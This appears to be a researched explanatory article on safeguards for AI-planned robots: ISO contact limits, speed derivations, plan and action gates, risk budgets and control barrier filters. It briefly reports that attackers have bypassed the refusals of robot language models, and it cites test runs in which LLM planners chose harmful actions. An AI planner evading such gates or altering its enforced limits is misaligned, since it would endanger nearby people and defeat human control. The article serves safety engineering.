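# Layered safeguards on AI-controlled robots: hard limits, target denylists and cumulative risk budgets

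## Where the safeguards sit between an instruction and a movement

Layered safeguards on AI-controlled robots restrict what a robot can physically do, whatever its AI system decides. There are three main kinds. Hard limits bound the force, speed, torque and position of the robot's movements. A denylist names the objects, people and places the robot may not act on or enter, and leaves it free to act on everything else. A cumulative risk budget caps the total risk of the robot's actions over a set period, such as a shift or a mission. Engineers combine them because each misses dangers that another catches.

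The AI system is usually a planner, the part of the robot's software, often a language model, that chooses which actions the robot takes and in what order. For decades, industrial robots had no such planner, which made their safety engineering simpler. A factory arm ran a fixed program inside a metal cage. Barez (2026) writes in *AI robots can go rogue* that the industrial standards of that period were based on the premise that anyone who can map an arm's path can bound its risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. Designers could foresee most of what might go wrong, so it was often enough for the robot to shut down when it reached a preset limit.

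*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a *Science Robotics* paper co-authored by Barez, argues that robots with AI planners need more than this. A planner told to clean up a spill interprets a kitchen it has never seen and works out steps that no engineer has reviewed. Whether those steps are dangerous depends on the surroundings. Barez gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where a limit on the arm's motion cannot prevent an accident without also preventing normal use, because the tilt, the flow and the path of the arm are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Attackers have also bypassed the refusals built into the language models of AI-controlled robots. The paper recommends explicit written rules for the AI, checkpoints at several stages of the system, and training data that include information about safety, according to GRASP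 Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), an account from the University of Pennsylvania, where several of the paper's authors work.

The old limits are still useful. Barez himself asks for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and for a physical emergency brake, because neither depends on the AI being right. The old premise also still holds for most machines at work. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million and note that most deployed robots still do a single repetitive job. Robey and colleagues' argument applies to the newer machines, which take instructions in ordinary language and work among people.

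### From a sentence to a torque

Suppose a nurse in a care home tells a one-armed robot on a wheeled base, "Bring Mrs Lee her water." The instruction passes through several stages before the robot moves.

The planner comes first. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the robot has a library of skills, such as moving to a place or grabbing an object, and a language model strings them together. For Mrs Lee the plan might read: go to the kitchen counter, grab the blue cup, go to Mrs Lee's chair, set the cup on her table. At this stage the task exists only as words, which name a cup and a person but specify no speed or force.

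Next, a hand-programmed skill or a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns "grab the blue cup" into motion. A VLA is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Either way, the robot must first link the words "blue cup" to a particular object in its camera images, a step known as grounding. The output is a stream of numerical targets. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes several forms these targets can take, including positions, velocities and torques (turning forces at the joints). If a network outputs positions, the next stage has to work out the forces needed to reach them, whereas a network that outputs torques takes on much of the work of keeping the arm stable.

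The motion controller compares the target with what the joint sensors measure and computes a torque for each joint. Gao and colleagues give a standard form of the calculation:

torque = K × (target angle − measured angle) + B × (target speed − measured speed) + f

K is the stiffness of the joint, B is its damping, and f compensates for gravity, friction or a load in the hand. The motors then apply the torque. The formula also explains a common accident that can happen even when the plan is correct. If the camera-based estimate of the counter's height is two centimetres too low, the hand meets the surface before it reaches its target. The difference between the target and measured angles then stays above zero, so the arm keeps pressing, and it presses hard if K is large.

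The stages also run at very different speeds. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand in which a planning program chose movements 10 times a second, while a position controller beneath it ran 1,000 times a second. Language models are far slower. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial AI models as robot planners, reports that two of the models took about 245 seconds on an average simulated tabletop task. A general-purpose model that the researchers tried as a safety reviewer needed roughly 20 seconds for each check. A controller running at 1,000 cycles a second issues 20,000 commands in that time, so a reviewer this slow cannot inspect every motor command. The controller works with angles and torques and has no representation of what a cup is for, and Gao and colleagues write that controllers "cannot resolve task-level mistakes".

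### A gate on the plan and a gate on the motor command

Kim and colleagues therefore place a checkpoint at each end of this path. The plan gate (their "decision gate") screens a plan before the robot starts on it. If the risk is too high, the gate blocks the plan, and the planner has to produce another or ask the user what was meant. The motor gate (their "action gate") is a safety filter, software that passes, changes or replaces each motor command during the movement to keep the robot within its limits. It can adjust the arm's path, substitute a nearby safe command, or trigger a fallback action such as a controlled retreat. Every proposal has to go through the gates, and no part of the AI may have a way around them.

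There are two checks because plans and movements can go wrong separately. If the planner mistakes a glass of denture cleaner for Mrs Lee's water, the robot will deliver it without any fault in its movement, so only the check on the plan can help. If the plan is right but Mrs Lee leans forward just as the arm arrives, the plan has already been approved, so the check on the movement has to protect her within a fraction of a second.

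Kim and colleagues argue for this design but report no experiment of their own. *SAGE* (2026) gives some idea of what gates catch. Its gate checks whether each planned step is possible when the planner proposes it. Across four language models and 38 tasks, it blocked 206 faulty actions before they reached the robot's actuators. Typical faults were picking up an object that the robot had not yet located and placing something in a closed container. In a separate test on household tasks, the gate made plans more valid but not more correct. An executable plan can still pursue the wrong goal, so this kind of check would not block the denture cleaner example.

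Further down the path, *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a gate that checks whether a motion proposed by the language model is physically safe. The gate withheld movement in 60.2% of cycles. In the starkest case, at a stairwell, the model had correctly recognised floor that a robot could cross, and only the motion check kept the robot from driving towards a descending staircase. This case is better evidence for the gate than the percentage, because an overcautious gate would also withhold movement often, and the withheld movements might not have caused accidents.

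Zhu and colleagues' system reviews the instruction, then each action that the planner proposes. It also pauses in the middle of a long skill, before the gripper opens or pours, because a release that was safe when the skill began may not be safe half a minute later. In 276 simulated runs with GPT-6 Astra as the planner, the share of runs that the researchers judged harmful fell from about 11% to zero. They counted potential harm as well, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The drop cannot be attributed to the checks alone, because the planner had also received the safety policy that the checks applied, and the researchers did not test the two measures separately.

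The gates helped least with Grok 4.7 as the planner of a physical arm, where harmful runs fell only from 10 in 13 to 5 in 13. Part of the harm came from unstable motion, as the arm struck the tabletop and hit its own wrist camera. Reviewers that judge an action's meaning from camera images do little about an action that the robot carries out badly. Conversely, in the same tests without the gates, Claude Opus 5.5 lowered a phone into a bowl of water along a path that a collision check would have allowed.

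If a single VLA turns the nurse's sentence directly into movements, the plan gate has no plan to check, and Kim and colleagues accept that the motor gate then becomes the main protection. They add that each small command can look reasonable while the sequence slowly uses up the clearance around the arm. The care-home robot is an intermediate case if its planner calls on a VLA for individual skills, because the plan gate can check the words "grab the blue cup" but not how the VLA grabs it.

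### How much, to what, and how much in total

A gate needs a rule for deciding which commands to stop, and each of the three safeguards supplies a different one. In the care home, the robot makes 1,000 arm movements a shift. Hard limits cap the arm's speed and force. The denylist rules out medicines, oxygen equipment and the stove as targets, and it also rules out grasping people, so the robot may put a cup in front of Mrs Lee but may not take hold of her arm. The budget allows a 1 in 1,000 chance per shift of harmful contact with a person. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a standard or a real installation.

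A home that ran the robot for three shifts a day, and used up the budget of a 1 in 1,000 chance of harmful contact each time, would expect about one harmful contact every eleven months. Spread evenly over the 1,000 movements in a shift, the budget leaves each movement a chance of one in a million. Rachman and colleagues note that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. At the same reliability, the care-home robot would make about 10 mistakes a shift. Most would be harmless, such as setting a cup down in the wrong spot, but the robot would stay within its budget only if no more than one mistake in 10,000 ended in a harmful contact.

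Hard limits restrict the magnitude of an action, such as how tightly a robot grips. Suppose a robot picks up a drinking glass at the kitchen counter, with nobody near, and squeezes until it breaks. A cap on gripping force would prevent this. The denylist would not, because glasses aren't on it, and neither would the risk budget, because the grip adds almost nothing to the chance of hurting a person (a budget that also counted breakages might). *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of failure with a bag of chips, where the robot has the right plan and the right object but crushes the contents. The natural place for this safeguard is the motor gate, because there is no force to measure before that point.

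A denylist restricts which objects the robot may act on. Suppose that on its way to Mrs Lee, the robot nudges the dial of her oxygen supply out of the way. The push is far below any sensible cap on speed or force, and the arm touches nobody, so it uses none of the budget for harmful contacts. The push is dangerous because of the object it moves. The plan gate can refuse the action if the dial appears in the plan. If the push is a by-product of reaching for the cup, the dial will not appear there, and the motor gate needs to enforce a forbidden zone around the equipment.

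The remaining safeguard limits the total risk over a shift. Suppose the budget for a shift is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful contact, and each movement carries a chance of 1 in 100,000. Even if every movement respects the caps and involves only permitted objects, the robot uses up the budget after 100 movements, and after 1,000 the combined chance is roughly 1 in 100, ten times the budget. A gate that examines one plan or command at a time can't catch this, because the 101st movement is no riskier than the first. The robot therefore has to keep a running total for the whole shift and add each movement's risk to it before the movement starts. In this case, the risk is the estimated chance of a harmful contact.

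## Hard limits on force, speed and space

Engineers usually take limits on how hard a robot may strike someone from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It allows four arrangements: the robot can stand still while a person is close, be guided by hand, keep its distance and stop before contact, or touch people as long as force and pressure stay below listed limits.

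ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated this material in its 2025 edition. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contact limits are now in a guidance annex, while the formulas for keeping robots at a distance from people are in a binding one. The main text requires the company that installs the robot to measure the forces and pressures of contact. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the limits themselves did not change.

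The 2025 edition excludes healthcare robots, service robots that deal with the public, and household robots, so it doesn't cover the care-home robot. The robot's designers can still use the edition's figures, and ISO says the principles may be useful in other areas of robotics. But those figures come from tests on working-age adults, so they may not suit a robot that hands cups to people like Mrs Lee.

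### Limits for each part of the body

ISO/TS 15066 sets a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each region of the body, and a contact has to stay within both. The pressure limit matters most when a small edge digs into the skin. A broad, padded surface exerts little pressure but may still put a heavy load on deeper tissue, which is why the force limit is also needed. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists both sets of values. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the force limits, along with the stiffness and moving mass that the specification assigns to each region.

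| Body region | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Clamping force (N) | Brief-impact force (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Moving mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | no higher value | 150 | 4.4 |
| Face | 110 | 65 | no higher value | 75 | 4.4 |
| Neck | 140–210 | 150 | 300 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Back and shoulders | 160–210 | 210 | 420 | 35 | 40 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 |
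| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 |
| Pelvis | 210 | 180 | 360 | 25 | 40 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 190–220 | 150 | 300 | 30 | 3 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 180–190 | 160 | 320 | 40 | 2 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 440 | 50 | 75 |
| Lower legs | 210–220 | 130 | 260 | 60 | 75 |

Ten newtons is about the weight of a litre of water, so the clamping limit for the chest is about the force of a 14 kg weight resting on it.

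Clamping means the robot traps a body part against something, such as a table or another part of the machine. In a brief impact, the body part is free to recoil. Tissue tolerates a short load better than a lasting one, so the limits for a brief impact are twice the clamping limits, except at the skull and face. DGUV tells designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot touch anyone's head.

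The two kinds of contact are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. ISO defines a contact as brief if the body part is free to recoil, whereas Zanella and colleagues cite a duration of less than half a second. If a robot pins a hand against a table and releases it after a tenth of a second, the hand is clamped under ISO's definition but briefly struck under the half-second rule, and the permitted force differs by a factor of two. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, call the specification's definitions logically conflicting. They used four commercial robots to show how different interpretations change the result of a risk assessment.

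The pressure limits come from a pain study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small metal block against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. According to DGUV, the limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below that pressure.

The force limits have a weaker basis. A German research institute derived them from 180 publications, aiming to keep any injury below the lowest grade of a standard injury scale. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, a later study led by the Fraunhofer institute IFF in Magdeburg, calls most of the specification's limits preliminary because nobody had checked the literature values on volunteers. The Magdeburg researchers tested 112 people with a hand-cranked press for clamping and a pendulum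 for impacts, and found that men and women have different pain thresholds in some parts of the body. The volunteers were aged 16 to 67, and a medical check excluded anyone whose existing condition might cause complications. The study therefore provides no data from people such as frail 85-year-old care-home residents, for whom a designer might want a safety margin.

### From a force to a speed

The practical way to keep an impact within these limits even if the robot does not react is to cap its speed beforehand. Braking after the robot detects contact is not reliable enough. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) cites measurements in which robots that inferred a collision from their motor currents reacted too slowly to reduce the first spike of force by much.

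The derivation treats the robot and the body part as two masses, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. The robot, of mass m_R, hits the stationary body part, of mass m_H, at speed v. The robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R × v / (m_R + m_H). At that moment the tissue is most compressed and the force peaks.

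The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before contact. The difference is ½ × μ × v², where μ combines the two masses:

1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

The missing energy is in the compressed tissue. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F² / 2k. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the speed gives the permitted value:

v = F / √(μk)

Zanella and colleagues point out that the formula applies whether the robot bounces off or stays in contact, because the force peaks before either happens.

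For the chest, the table gives a force limit of 280 N for a brief impact, a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and an effective mass of 40 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 15 kg, μ is about 10.9 kg and the permitted speed is 0.54 m/s, roughly a slow walking pace. At this speed the chest compresses by about 11 mm, and the force peaks about 33 milliseconds after first contact, far too soon for a language model to react.

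The robot's mass of 15 kg is an estimate. ISO/TS 15066 adds half the mass of the moving parts to the full mass of the load, so an arm with 26 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 15 kg. With a 12 kg load, the same arm counts as 25 kg, and the permitted speed for contact with a person's chest falls to 0.45 m/s.

Mrs Lee's posture matters more than the load. If her back is against the chair, her chest cannot recoil, and all the energy the robot loses goes into tissue. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body mass as infinite in such cases, which makes μ equal to the robot's mass. To be cautious, the rows below for trapped body parts also use the lower clamping force.

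| Contact | Robot mass (kg) | Force limit (N) | Permitted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil | 15 | 280 | 0.54 |
| Chest, free to recoil, heavier load | 25 | 280 | 0.45 |
| Chest against a chair back | 15 | 140 | 0.23 |
| Hand, free to recoil | 15 | 280 | 1.35 |
| Hand against a table | 15 | 140 | 0.13 |
| Face, free to recoil | 15 | 65 | 0.13 |

The two rows for the hand differ by a factor of ten because a free hand is light enough for the arm to knock aside, while a trapped hand has to absorb the whole impact. The figure for the face is a calculation and does not mean that contact there is allowed. A designer who cannot rule out the contacts in the worst rows has to run the arm at 0.13 m/s whenever someone is within reach. At that speed, the robot's 1,000 movements per shift take a little over two hours in total if each covers a metre, compared with about half an hour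 at 0.54 m/s.

This cost gives designers a reason to look for slack in the formula. The estimate of the robot's mass is an obvious candidate, because the mass that a person would actually feel depends on the arm's posture and on the direction of the blow. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi give the exact expression:

1/m_R = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

Here u is the direction of the blow, M describes how the arm's mass is distributed over its joints, and J relates the movement of the joints to that of the point of contact. In many postures the result is below the ISO estimate and would permit a higher speed. In some it is above, and Zanella and colleagues warn that the ISO estimate then permits too high a speed.

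Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi also propose a controller that makes the arm yield as if it were lighter, and report higher permitted speeds in simulation. Those higher limits would depend on the controller working correctly during the few hundredths of a second of impact, whereas a limit based on the arm's actual weight would not.

Measured collisions suggest that padding is a safer way to gain speed. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compared forces measured on two commercial arms with the formula. For clamping, the formula prescribed 0.13 m/s, but a pressure-sensitive skin that triggered the emergency stop allowed 0.45 m/s. The skin cushions the blow and detects it with little of the delay that makes detection by motor current ineffective. The result applies to those arms with that skin, and another robot would need its own measurements.

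### Keeping enough distance to stop

A robot that is not allowed to touch anyone needs a minimum distance in place of a maximum force. ISO/TS 15066 calculates this protective separation distance as a sum of six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

As an illustration, suppose the care-home robot's arm moves towards a nurse at 1 m/s. Its sensors and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop.

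- S_h is how far the person can move before the robot is at rest. At 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption for someone walking, this is 0.64 m.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, here 0.10 m.
- S_s is how far it moves while braking, here 0.15 m.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds, say 0.10 m.
- Z_d is the error in the person's measured position, say 0.05 m.
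- Z_r is the error in the robot's own position, say 0.01 m.

The total is 1.05 m, and the nurse's own movement accounts for more than half of it. Slowing the arm to 0.25 m/s with the same deceleration reduces the total to about 0.47 m, mainly because the nurse has less time to walk before the arm stops. The assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s is too low if somebody runs or falls towards the robot. Zanella and colleagues observe that a person can still collide with a robot that has stopped correctly.

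A robot that must stay half a metre from everyone cannot put a cup into Mrs Lee's hand, but one that always follows the contact limits crosses even an empty corridor very slowly. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes earlier methods that combine both rules, in which the robot follows the separation rule while people are far away and switches to the contact limits as they come close. The care-home robot would need to do this, and its safety would then also depend on the sensors used to choose between the rules.

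### Enforcement below the planner

The values from these formulas work as hard limits only if something other than the planner enforces them. When installers measure contact forces, DGUV tells them to ignore any cap on force or speed that is not a recognised safety function. They must switch such caps off for the test or assume the highest speed and force the robot can reach. By that rule, they would have to ignore both an instruction in the planner's prompt to move gently and a VLA's trained tendency to slow down near people.

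A safety-rated controller enforces the limits. This separate computer, or separate part of the robot's control unit, checks the joint sensors and stops the arm when a reading crosses a limit. Some safety filters instead look for a nearby command that would be allowed. DGUV says the controller usually has to monitor torque or force, speed, and position on robots that may touch people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also covers standstill monitoring and limits on stopping time and stopping distance.

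Engineers grade safety functions by performance level, a scale from a to e for how rarely a function may fail dangerously. Level d means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, and level b means fewer than one in 100,000 hours. According to Hartmann and colleagues, level b is enough under ISO 10218:2025 for robots whose arm weighs at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 N and moves at no more than 0.25 m/s. All others need level d. DGUV also asks that no single fault be able to disable the function, which in practice usually requires two channels that check each other.

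At performance level d, the care-home robot's speed limit has less than an 8 in a million chance of failing dangerously during an eight-hour shift. That is under 1% of the shift's risk budget of 1 in 1,000, and a failure hurts someone only if the planner also sends a dangerous command while a person is in the way. Performance levels measure how reliably the controller enforces a limit, so a limit of 0.54 m/s can meet level d even if the person near the robot needs a limit of 0.23 m/s.

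The safety settings need protection too, because anyone who can change a limit can remove it. ISO 10218:2025 requires safeguards against unauthorised changes, as well as checksums, which are short codes calculated from the settings that reveal any alteration. This should mean that a robot's AI planner can read the limits but has no way to change them.

When the safety controller intervenes, the stop often ends with safe torque off, in which a circuit in the motor drive blocks the current that turns the motor, so no software command can produce torque. The drive can do this immediately, or the controller can first brake the arm under power and cut the torque once it is still. Spring-loaded brakes then hold the joints, because an arm without power would sag under its own weight. If the brakes lock while the arm is pressing someone against a wall, they can trap that person, so DGUV requires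 a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

The simplest way to enforce a limit is a mechanical stop, a block of metal that a joint cannot move past. It needs no power or software and works as long as nobody removes it, but it is crude because it blocks the same angle whether or not anyone is there. Software limits in the safety controller can be finer. For example, they can keep the hand below table height, away from people's heads. DGUV recommends such zones to protect the head and neck, but it has fixed workstations in mind, where the worker stands in a known place. On a robot with a wheeled base, the joint sensors show where the hand is relative to the robot, but not where the robot is relative to Mrs Lee. A zone that follows her depends on cameras or scanners, which are harder to bring to level d than joint sensors.

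### Where fixed numbers fail

A limit on force assumes blunt contact. Suppose the robot holds a utensil with an edge of half a square centimetre and strikes Mrs Lee's breastbone with 280 N, the limit for a brief impact. The pressure is 560 N/cm², but the limit at that point is 240 N/cm², even after doubling for a brief impact. ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the robot's surface, but a robot that fetches things may pick up a sharp object. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, which makes collaborative robots, asked at a 2016 conference whether a weak robot is acceptable if its job is to handle a knife.

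ISO 10218:2025 drops the term "collaborative robot" for this kind of reason. Only an application, meaning the robot with its tool, load and task, can qualify as collaborative. This works well in a factory, where the installer can identify and measure the tool in advance, but the care-home robot has a new application each time its planner chooses a new object. Force and speed limits also don't account for temperature, so the contact formula gives the same result for a cup of hot tea as for a cup of cold water. ISO 10218 refers to a separate standard for hot surfaces.

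Wrong data about the load cause a less visible failure. If the safety controller is set for a 2 kg load but the arm is carrying 12 kg, the controller still permits 0.54 m/s. A blow to the chest at that speed peaks at about 330 N, nearly a fifth above the limit, and no alarm sounds because the speed is within its cap. Factory arms mostly lift parts whose weight the installer has entered, but a care-home robot lifts whatever the planner selects. The safe setting for a care-home robot is therefore the heaviest load its gripper can hold, which makes it move more slowly even when it carries something as light as a teacup.

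The limits also apply to one contact at a time. If the arm brushes Mrs Lee's forearm at 100 N on every delivery, each touch is well below the 320 N limit for a brief impact, so the safety controller would allow the fortieth just as it allowed the first. Whether repetition does harm is uncertain. The Magdeburg researchers left only about five seconds between impacts and cite earlier work that found no clear evidence that such repetition shifts the pain threshold. Those findings concern pain in working-age adults over a short session, so they are weak evidence about bruising in old skin over weeks. A draft ISO report on contact with moving machinery groups contacts by frequency as well as type, but the robot still needs a cumulative budget to catch repetition during operation.

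Energy limits, which some researchers prefer to force limits, do not close these gaps. Zanella and colleagues note that a needle causes sharp pain at the same energy at which a foam ball causes little or none. They also cite research showing that a robot within its energy limit can still move suddenly and dangerously if it releases the energy quickly, which is why some controllers cap power as well.

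### Robots that fall when the power goes

All the stops described so far rely on a robot being safe, or at least still, without power. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, and cutting the power stops those corrections. In a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in 2026, the safety engineer Michele Silva, who works for the firm Reynolds & Moore, warned that a humanoid without power could topple onto somebody and crush them. Some humanoids weigh close to 90 kg.

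A falling robot would far exceed the usual contact limits. By the contact formula, the chest stores about 1.6 joules at its 280 N limit. An 80 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.9 m releases about 700 joules. Only part of that would reach a person underneath, but even one hundredth would be more than four times the chest's energy limit.

Manufacturers are trying several ways to deal with falls. Neura Robotics says that after a fault, such as a knee joint that stops responding, its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself in a controlled way. Both responses need motors and software that still work after the fault. Safe torque off therefore has to wait until the end of the manoeuvre, and the balance controller becomes part of the safety system, so its reliability has to be proven too. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting the battery and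 electronics into a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Agility Robotics keeps its humanoids at one car-parts factory inside a Plexiglas cage. The care-home robot has wheels, so its designers can largely remove the hazard of a fall before they write any software.

ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It covers two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots, because the committee found it easier to define loss of stability than a humanoid. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that the project received formal approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, and that ISO aims to publish the standard around May 2028. Until then, manufacturers have no finished standard that covers these robots falling.

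The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and changes to the AI Act's timetable do not delay it, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a guide for the trade publication Robot Magazine. The guide covers five ISO texts that bear on humanoids and legged robots, none of which had been published. One of them, the new edition of the service robot standard ISO 13482, was awaiting final approval. Manufacturers can still sell these robots, but they will have to demonstrate safety without a standard written for them. According to the guide, the applicable rules also depend on use, so the same humanoid may come under different standards on a production line and in a service role.

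There is little evidence of actual harm. Mint mentions two widely shared mishaps, a humanoid that danced out of control in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Mint gives no cause or measurement of force for either, so any claim that a planner or a missing limit was to blame is unproven. Humanoid makers told the newspaper they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by one of these robots. They have a commercial interest in that answer, and few humanoids yet work close to people, so the absence of known serious injuries is weak evidence that the machines would be safe in a care home. The kick does expose a gap in the table's figures, because the pain studies behind them tested no small children.

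## Filters that correct a command before it reaches the motors

A robot can obey its speed limit and still hit a wall. Suppose the care-home robot's wheeled base may drive at up to 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². The stopping distance from speed v with braking a is v²/(2a), which is 0.25 m at full speed. If the sensors and software take 0.1 seconds to react, the robot rolls another 0.10 m before it slows down, so it needs 0.35 m. But the speed limit still allows it to drive at 1 m/s when it is 0.2 m from the wall, which is too close to stop. It would hit the wall at about 0.45 m/s if it reacted instantly, and at about 0.77 m/s with the delay.

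An action that breaks no limit now can put a system in a state where every later action ends in failure, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Lowering the speed cap is a poor remedy, because the robot would have to stay below about 0.45 m/s to be safe 5 cm from the wall, and a fixed cap would impose that limit in an empty corridor too. The safety filter has to take the robot's current position and speed into account so that the permitted speed falls as the wall gets closer.

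### Braking before it is too late

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a formula for how much room the robot has left. Let d be the distance left before the robot reaches a margin it must keep from the wall. Then

h = d − v²/(2a)

is the distance that would remain if the robot braked as hard as it could from now on. While h is positive, the robot can still stop in time. At zero it has to brake fully at once, and below zero it will cross the margin whatever it does.

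The filter requires h to shrink no faster than α times h, where α is a number the designer chooses:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

As h gets smaller, it may only shrink more slowly, so it approaches zero without passing it. To turn this into a limit on the command, let u be the acceleration towards the wall, with negative values for braking. The distance d shrinks at rate v, and v changes at rate u, so h changes at rate −v − vu/a. Putting that into the condition and solving for u gives

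u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

For example, a robot moving at 1 m/s with d = 0.4 m and α = 5 has a reserve h of 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 m. Its u can therefore be at most 2 × (0.75 − 1) = −0.5, which means it must brake at 0.5 m/s² or harder. If the planner's command would speed the robot up, the filter replaces it with braking at 0.5 m/s². If the command already brakes at 0.8 m/s², the filter passes it unchanged.

| Distance left, d (m) | Reserve, h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration at 1 m/s (m/s²) |
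|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.40 | +2.0 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | −1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −2.0 |

With α = 2, the filter would start braking the robot from 1 m/s when d was 0.75 m. With α = 10, it would let the robot cruise at 1 m/s until d was 0.35 m and then brake harder. A designer could also lower α as the shift's risk budget is used up.

In the general form, the filter looks for the smallest change to the command that meets the condition. If u₀ is the command from the planner or VLA, the filter solves

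minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For an arm, u contains a value for each direction of movement or each joint, and every obstacle adds a constraint. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016, later published in a peer-reviewed control journal) proves that any sufficiently smooth controller whose commands meet a barrier condition keeps the system inside its safe set. The proof does not depend on who or what proposed the original command, so it also covers commands from a neural network that nobody can verify. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) lists uses in cars, quadrotors, walking robots and groups of robots.

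The hard part is finding a suitable h. If the designer had used the plain distance, h = d, with α = 5, the condition would be v ≤ 5d, which permits 1 m/s until the robot is 0.2 m from the margin. At that speed the robot needs 0.25 m to stop, so the filter would fail much as the speed cap did. A valid h must account for what the motors can do, and for an arm with many joints, h often has no simple formula.

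### Clamping, prediction, reachability and logic

Clamping is the simplest correction. If the planner commands 1.4 m/s and the cap is 1 m/s, the filter sends 1 m/s. Clamping uses no model of the robot or its surroundings, so it can't keep the robot from driving into a wall.

A predictive filter replaces the formula for h with a simulation. Before passing a command, it simulates the robot following the planner for one more step and then carrying out a fallback, such as full braking. The filter passes the command if the simulated robot stops in time. Otherwise, the robot carries out the fallback that passed this check in the previous step, so it always has a way to stop. In the corridor, with a step of 0.1 seconds and d = 0.4 m, the filter lets the robot continue at 1 m/s to 0.3 m. Another step would leave only 0.2 m, which is too short to stop in, so the robot brakes fully at 0.3 m and stops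 5 cm short of the margin.

Such a filter can be too cautious if it tests the fallback only one step ahead. *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, a preprint (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), compares this approach, known as model predictive shielding, with gatekeeper, which looks for the longest time the robot can follow its original commands and still fall back safely. In one simulation, a robot had to get through a hallway that a faster obstacle kept sweeping from end to end, with a single side pocket to hide in. Under model predictive shielding, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and did not reach its goal. With gatekeeper, it hid from the first pass, then drove on to the goal. The robot followed its original commands in 87.5% of steps with gatekeeper and 55.3% with model predictive shielding. These figures average only five trials, and one of the paper's authors helped develop gatekeeper.

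A predictive filter keeps the robot within its limits but doesn't by itself ensure that the robot settles on its target. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds separate stability guarantees and demonstrates them on a driver-assistance system.

Reachability analysis works out in advance, for every possible state of the robot, whether some sequence of commands can still avoid failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes how this calculation produces a monitor that detects when failure has become unavoidable and a policy that makes the best effort to avoid it. For the robot in the corridor, the calculation gives the same answer as the barrier function, that d must be at least v²/(2a). The calculation is far harder for an arm with seven joints, whose state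 consists of seven angles and seven speeds. Even ten values for each would make 100 trillion combinations. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the result, which weakens the guarantee.

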